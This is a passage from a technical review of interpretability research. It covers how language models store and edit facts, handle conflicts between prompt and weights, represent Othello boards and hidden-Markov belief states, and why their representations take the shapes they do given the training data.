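Inferring a fact's location from a successful edit is just as risky. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. This weakens the case that ROME confirmed the memory hypothesis.

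Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the most persuasive reply to Hase and colleagues in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, which tests whether edits last. They fine-tuned selected parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to assign athletes the wrong sports. They chose the parts either by causal tracing or by finding the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy for the sport rose fastest, since they took those layers to perform the lookup. They then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half.

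As much as 63% of the old knowledge came back after edits based on tracing, compared with only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over far better to multiple-choice questions. After the tracing-based edits, a probe could still recover the athlete's original sport almost perfectly from the early layers. Tracing had apparently identified components that extract the fact, so changing them hid the fact without removing it. Editing random sets of MLPs worked less well than editing the lookup layers, so Wang and Veitch's objection is weaker here. But the advantage of the lookup edits mostly disappeared when Guo and colleagues reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf.

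So the three-step account can guide editing even if layer-by-layer tracing scores can't. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on more models supports Hase and colleagues. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing scores and editing success were closely correlated in LLaDA (0.98) but much less so in Dream (0.33).

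Editing a model's weights while keeping the prompt the same can also test where an answer comes from. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and compared attribution graphs from before and after. The features that changed concerned the two cities' history and geography as well as their names. Across 24 such edits, activating the top 5% of the newly active features in the unedited model raised the new answer's score by 9.98, while activating an equal number of features chosen by their influence on the answer raised it by 5.90. Choosing features by influence worked equally well or better for suppressing the old answer. The comparison shows how an edited fact reaches the output, but the original fact may have taken a different route.

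### When the prompt contradicts the weights

In all these experiments, only the weights held the answer, but a prompt can also contain one. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, give the example "Redefine pi as 6. The value of pi is", which a model can complete by copying the 6 or recalling 3.14. A similar question won a prize in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and Jin and Harrasse report that larger models rely more on memory.

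*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and tracked the scores of "Google", the answer from the prompt, and "Apple", the answer from the weights, through the layers. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings that attention layers have the most influence on which answer scores higher and that some heads specialise in one of the two answers. But heads specialised much less in the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

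Some of these heads seem to lower the score of whatever answer could be copied from the prompt, much as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the name they attend to. When the prompt contains a false redefinition, this helps the fact, so the heads can look like "fact heads" that could be amplified to make a model more truthful. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) used true redefinitions instead, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple", and found that the same heads suppressed "Apple".

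When the redefinition in the prompt is true, the answer alone doesn't reveal its source. "Apple" could come from the prompt or the weights, and ablating one route may change nothing if the other is enough to produce the answer. Prompts that contradict the weights avoid this problem because each source supports a different word.

According to *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), earlier work traced the outcome of conflicts between the prompt and the weights to a small set of "memory heads" and "context heads" in later layers, and found that disabling them shifts which source a model relies on. But these labels may not be stable. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' finding that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. They also found that the combined effect of several interventions is not always the sum of their separate effects.

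*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined conflicts between two answers that are both stored in the weights. Intervening on heads that contributed to at least half of 1,000 conflicts had only a modest effect. The paper concludes that models probably have no general circuit for settling conflicts. Instead, separate circuits retrieve the two answers, and the stronger signal determines the output.

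If conflicts between prompt and weights work the same way, the model has no separate step that chooses between the two sources. It answers "6" when copying raises the score of "6" by more than recall raises the score of the usual value. Predicting the answer requires knowing how strong each signal is, which depends partly on how well known the fact is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) studied cases where the stored answer also competes with the one in the prompt, for example because the model has already given it. Each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following the prompt by 31% to 40%. For a model that follows the prompt 80% of the time, one such increase would reduce this to between 71% and 73%.

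### The route and the entry

A recall circuit explains how the model retrieves "basketball", but not why the weights store that sport. The same circuit could retrieve a different one. Yao and colleagues found that ROME adds new information mainly at the edited layer, and that attention heads then carry it to the end of the prompt. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may therefore reach "Paris" in much the same way as it once reached "Seattle".

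The Google DeepMind team similarly distinguishes how a network produces a behavior from why it does. To study why, the team suggests influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a model's output.

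## Othello and hidden Markov processes: what training data put into representations

The clearest evidence of why a network has its representations comes from small networks trained on a board game or a simple random process, because researchers generate the training data themselves and know exactly what it contains. For models trained on ordinary text, researchers have to work from word counts, or change part of the data and retrain.

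### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips every line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs, so a disc can change colour many times during a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of the squares played, such as "C5" and "D6". It was given no information about the rules, the colours or the layout of the board.

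After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than their error of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error as low as 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 26% on the random one. This gap shows that training put the board state into the activations, since a probe that worked out the board for itself would have done so with random weights too. In the digit-extraction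 network, by contrast, some quantities were nearly as decodable before training as after it.

To test whether the network uses the board, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 missing or illegal moves per case, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. The average was 0.06 for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can apply what it learned about legal moves to positions that never occurred in training.

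The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs by color. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these got up to 99.6% of squares right. A linear probe can't convert ownership into color, because it would have to reverse its answer on every other move. Adding a single direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors per case. The training task helps explain why the network labels discs by owner. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network has to play both sides in turn, and that labeling discs this way lets it use one set of rules for both.

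### How the network works out the board

A transformer can't update the board after each move, as a person following the game would. Each layer can read only what earlier layers produced, so if layer 5 completes the board for move 20, only layer 6 and later layers can use it at move 21. Each update would therefore need a later layer than the one before, but the network has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves.

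An interim report from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, suggests that the network relies on many local rules instead. One rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the error. The network's estimate for a square often rises and falls from layer to layer, as one would expect if such rules were outweighing each other.

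The evidence is better for the next stage, in which the network uses the board to find legal moves. Of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, 75.2% are detected almost perfectly by neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each serve a single move. Silencing such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move they serve by only 1.5 percentage points on average and barely affected other moves. The report doesn't rule out that the network also has one compact algorithm, but its best guess is that the network has only the rules, much as in the arithmetic of large language models.

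The Othello network doesn't always depend on the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it gets every square right. This becomes more common towards the end of the game, when most empty squares are legal and a cruder rule may be enough. But changing the board represented in the activations still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network probably uses both methods in parallel. Tracking the board helped the network predict the training data, but the data didn't determine how the network would compute the board.

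### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves of an Othello game completely determine the board. But most texts leave readers uncertain about the situation behind the words, so a good predictor has to keep track of several possibilities. The standard toy model for this is a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step.

One simple process repeats a three-step cycle, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be either. An observer who knows the cycle but joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of 1/3 for each step. Suppose the first token is 0. It came from either the fixed-0 step, which always emits 0, or the random step, which emits 0 half the time. The fixed-0 step is therefore twice as likely, so the observer should believe that a fixed 1 comes next with probability 2/3 and a fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

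| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance of a 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In general, if the row vector η lists the current beliefs and the next token is x, the new beliefs are

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where the entry in row i and column j of T(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

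Three rows of the table have the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it. After "0, 1", the token after next is certain to be a 0, while after "1, 0" the probability of a 0 there is 1/4. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would therefore lose information it needs one step later.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep this information. They used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The beliefs an ideal observer could hold form a fractal in that triangle. The researchers trained a transformer on the output of Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream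 to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the whole arrangement could be recovered only from all the layers together. That makes sense, because the last layer needs only the information used to predict the next token.

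The update formula would make a good algorithmic description because it is short and anyone can run it. But Shai and colleagues showed only that the beliefs are present and did not look for a circuit that updates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses this problem and interprets attention as moving information inside the triangle until it builds the final geometry.

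### From toy processes to language models

Language models seem to form similar beliefs about processes that appear only in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models the output of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from the residual stream, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. The models must have inferred the details of each process from the prompt, using a general ability acquired in training.

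Strings of tokens from a hidden Markov model are still very unlike prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process in such experiments dictates the entire language, so it hides a variable in ordinary-looking text instead. The paper also distinguishes two easily confused kinds of geometry. If a text leaves the month unclear, the model's belief is a set of twelve probabilities. The model also arranges the twelve months relative to one another, and the theory of belief states doesn't obviously explain that arrangement.

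### Why the months form a circle

Language models arrange the months in a circle, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this shape from word counts. Their theory is about word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector. Training pushes the dot product of the vectors for words i and j towards approximately

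M(i, j) = log(P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)))

where P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other and P(i) and P(j) are how often each appears overall. The score is positive if the words keep company more than chance would predict.

In Wikipedia, the score for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. An example with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose a season scores 1 with itself, 0.2 with its neighbours and −0.6 with the opposite season. These scores equal 0.2 + 0.8 cos θ, where θ is 0, 90 or 180 degrees respectively. Vectors whose dot products equal these scores therefore share one component and are otherwise spaced a quarter turn apart around a circle.

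With more words, the solution is a sum of waves. If the score falls off exponentially with distance, the wave that completes n cycles a year has an amplitude close to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ is larger when the score falls off more slowly. The wave with one cycle is the largest and gives the circle, and the faster waves add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and in the Wikipedia embeddings this curve has kinks at the two world wars, about which there are unusually many articles. The activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B show much the same shapes, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

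Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation by setting the co-occurrence count for every pair of months to the level expected by chance. The embeddings still placed the months in a circle, in the right order, because each month's position in the year can be recovered from its links to seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach". Ten highly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle does not depend on any particular sentences about months, so deleting a few of them would not remove it.

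*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. It proves that if the counts for a family of words stay the same under a group of rearrangements, the embeddings are built from that group's irreducible representations. Researchers found the same matrices in networks trained to multiply group elements. For major and minor chords, the theory yields the circle of fifths.

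A circle that comes from word counts may play no part in a calculation. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but answers questions about them by ordinary addition. Some circles don't come from word counts. In the full table of sums modulo 113, every number appears equally often with every other number and with every answer, so pair counts contain no information. The circles in the modular addition network must come from the relation among all three numbers in each sum.

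### How often a fact occurs

Counts from the training data also help predict how a model represents facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a single linear map, o ≈ Ws + b. Here s is the model's activation at the subject's name, and o is the activation that produces the answer. They tested each map by using it to edit one subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar.

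The success rate of these edits correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. It passed 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which the researchers had checkpoints, it made no difference when in training a relation reached the threshold.

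Frequency isn't the whole explanation. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, even though stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The edits worked for 44% of the stars, so the model must recall many of these facts in a way that one linear map doesn't capture. Merullo and colleagues also observed the counts without changing them, so common relations might be linear for some other reason, such as being simpler.

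The link can also be used in reverse, to estimate what was in a model's training data. A predictor fitted to OLMo used the quality of GPT-J's linear maps to estimate how often each answer occurred in GPT-J's training data. 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten, but some were far off. Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 for the fact about Prince William's mother and 131 for the fact about Prince Harry's.

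### Tracing a circuit to its training examples

Influence functions estimate what would change if a model had trained slightly more on one example. For a training example z and a test example t, the influence is

−∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(t)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss on an example responds to small changes in the weights, and H measures how the training loss curves around the current weights. In a model with one weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 10 give an influence of −0.6. Increasing the weight of z in training by a small amount ε would change the loss on t by about −0.6ε, so z helps with t. For a language model, H is far too large to invert exactly, so researchers approximate it layer by layer.

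Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied this to circuits. They replaced the loss on t with a measure of how well a single attention head performs its function, and considered only that head's weights. They studied induction heads and previous-token heads, which together do the copying in the "Dursley" example, in four Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million parameters.

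The texts that contributed most to induction heads were full of repetition, including XML, LaTeX, computer code, database rows and gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". One would expect this if a model learns to copy because copying improves its predictions, and Chen and colleagues confirmed it by retraining. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had almost no effect.

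However, the heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the influential texts. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the data during the period when they normally form. So the repetitive texts speed up a process that most of the training data support, and the circuit doesn't originate in any small set of documents.

This helps to explain an older finding, described in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025). Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and found that all those with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same point, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues found that influential texts were spread evenly through training, so the jump comes from steady learning, as in grokking,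 rather than from a burst of unusual data.

Circuits for facts seem to develop differently. According to Kendiukhov, models trained on new facts quickly form a rough circuit, then refine it while its connections stay mostly the same. The parts that extract a fact appear in the middle and deeper layers before the earlier layers improve their representation of the subject.

Influence functions have so far worked more convincingly for attention heads than for features or whole circuits. Chen and colleagues tried them on features from sparse autoencoders, but only in preliminary experiments. Their method also measures only a training text's direct effect on a head, so it would miss a text that helps an induction head by first improving the previous-token head that the induction head depends on.

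### Telling the possible sources apart

A representation's form may come from the data, the architecture, the training procedure or the probe that found it. The probe is the easiest to control for. Besides testing random weights, researchers can scramble the labels. When Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but shuffled which text was paired with which point, their linear map put every activation near the centre of the triangle, so the map could not have produced the fractal on its own.

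To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data, researchers train different networks on the same data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) did this with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral, and compared their representations directly. It reports stronger evidence that such models learn the board. Shai and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment that found the geometry of beliefs in recurrent networks as well. Both results suggest that these representations come from the data. Other details depend on the model's design. For example, Gemma 2 2B splits years into digits, so it gives similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935, regardless of what happened in those years.

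The effect of the training procedure is harder to isolate, because we need to compare a trained network with one that does the same task using weights that training would not have produced. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein wrote by hand. It predicts the process with two random bits perfectly, but its beliefs can't be read linearly. A transformer can therefore predict well without storing beliefs in a linear form, so something about ordinary training must favour that form. In the modular addition networks, the random starting weights determined which frequencies each network used, which neither the data nor the architecture could explain.

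The only way to show what the data contribute is to change them and train again. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on random games and another on championship games. In the network trained on random games, the squares that affected a prediction were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as they do to strong players. But that network was trained on about 112,000 games instead of 20 million, so strategy may not be the only cause of the difference.

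Training data can affect how well a model applies a rule even when the rule stays the same. Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on invented worlds with exact rules. The model predicted the results of five kinds of action correctly 98.7% of the time when trained on only those five, but 47.7% of the time when given the same amount of training on 20 kinds, although the rules for the original five were unchanged. The study measured only the model's answers, so it can't show whether the representations also changed.

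### What remains unexplained in large models

Experiments that change the training data have mostly used small models, because training a large one repeatedly costs too much. Chen and colleagues ranked influential texts for models with up to 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain those models to check the rankings.

Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary language, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs and look for them in a language model. Representing those beliefs exactly would also take more dimensions than the residual stream has. Shai and colleagues conclude that a language model could only store a compressed version, and they don't know what that version would keep.

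The theory based on word counts gives each word a single vector, whereas a language model adjusts a word's vector to its context. "May" is both a month and a verb, which distorts its position among the months in word embeddings. In Gemma 2 2B, when the prompt makes the meaning clear, the vectors for the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how this happens, or of why models also develop geometric structures for hierarchies of concepts.

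Researchers can use the statistics of a text to predict that a model will track a board, represent certain belief states or place the months in a circle. The largest gap is that they can't yet predict which operations the model will perform on these representations. The rules of Othello are consistent with both a compact procedure and hundreds of local rules, so researchers had to examine the network's internals to find evidence of which it had learned.
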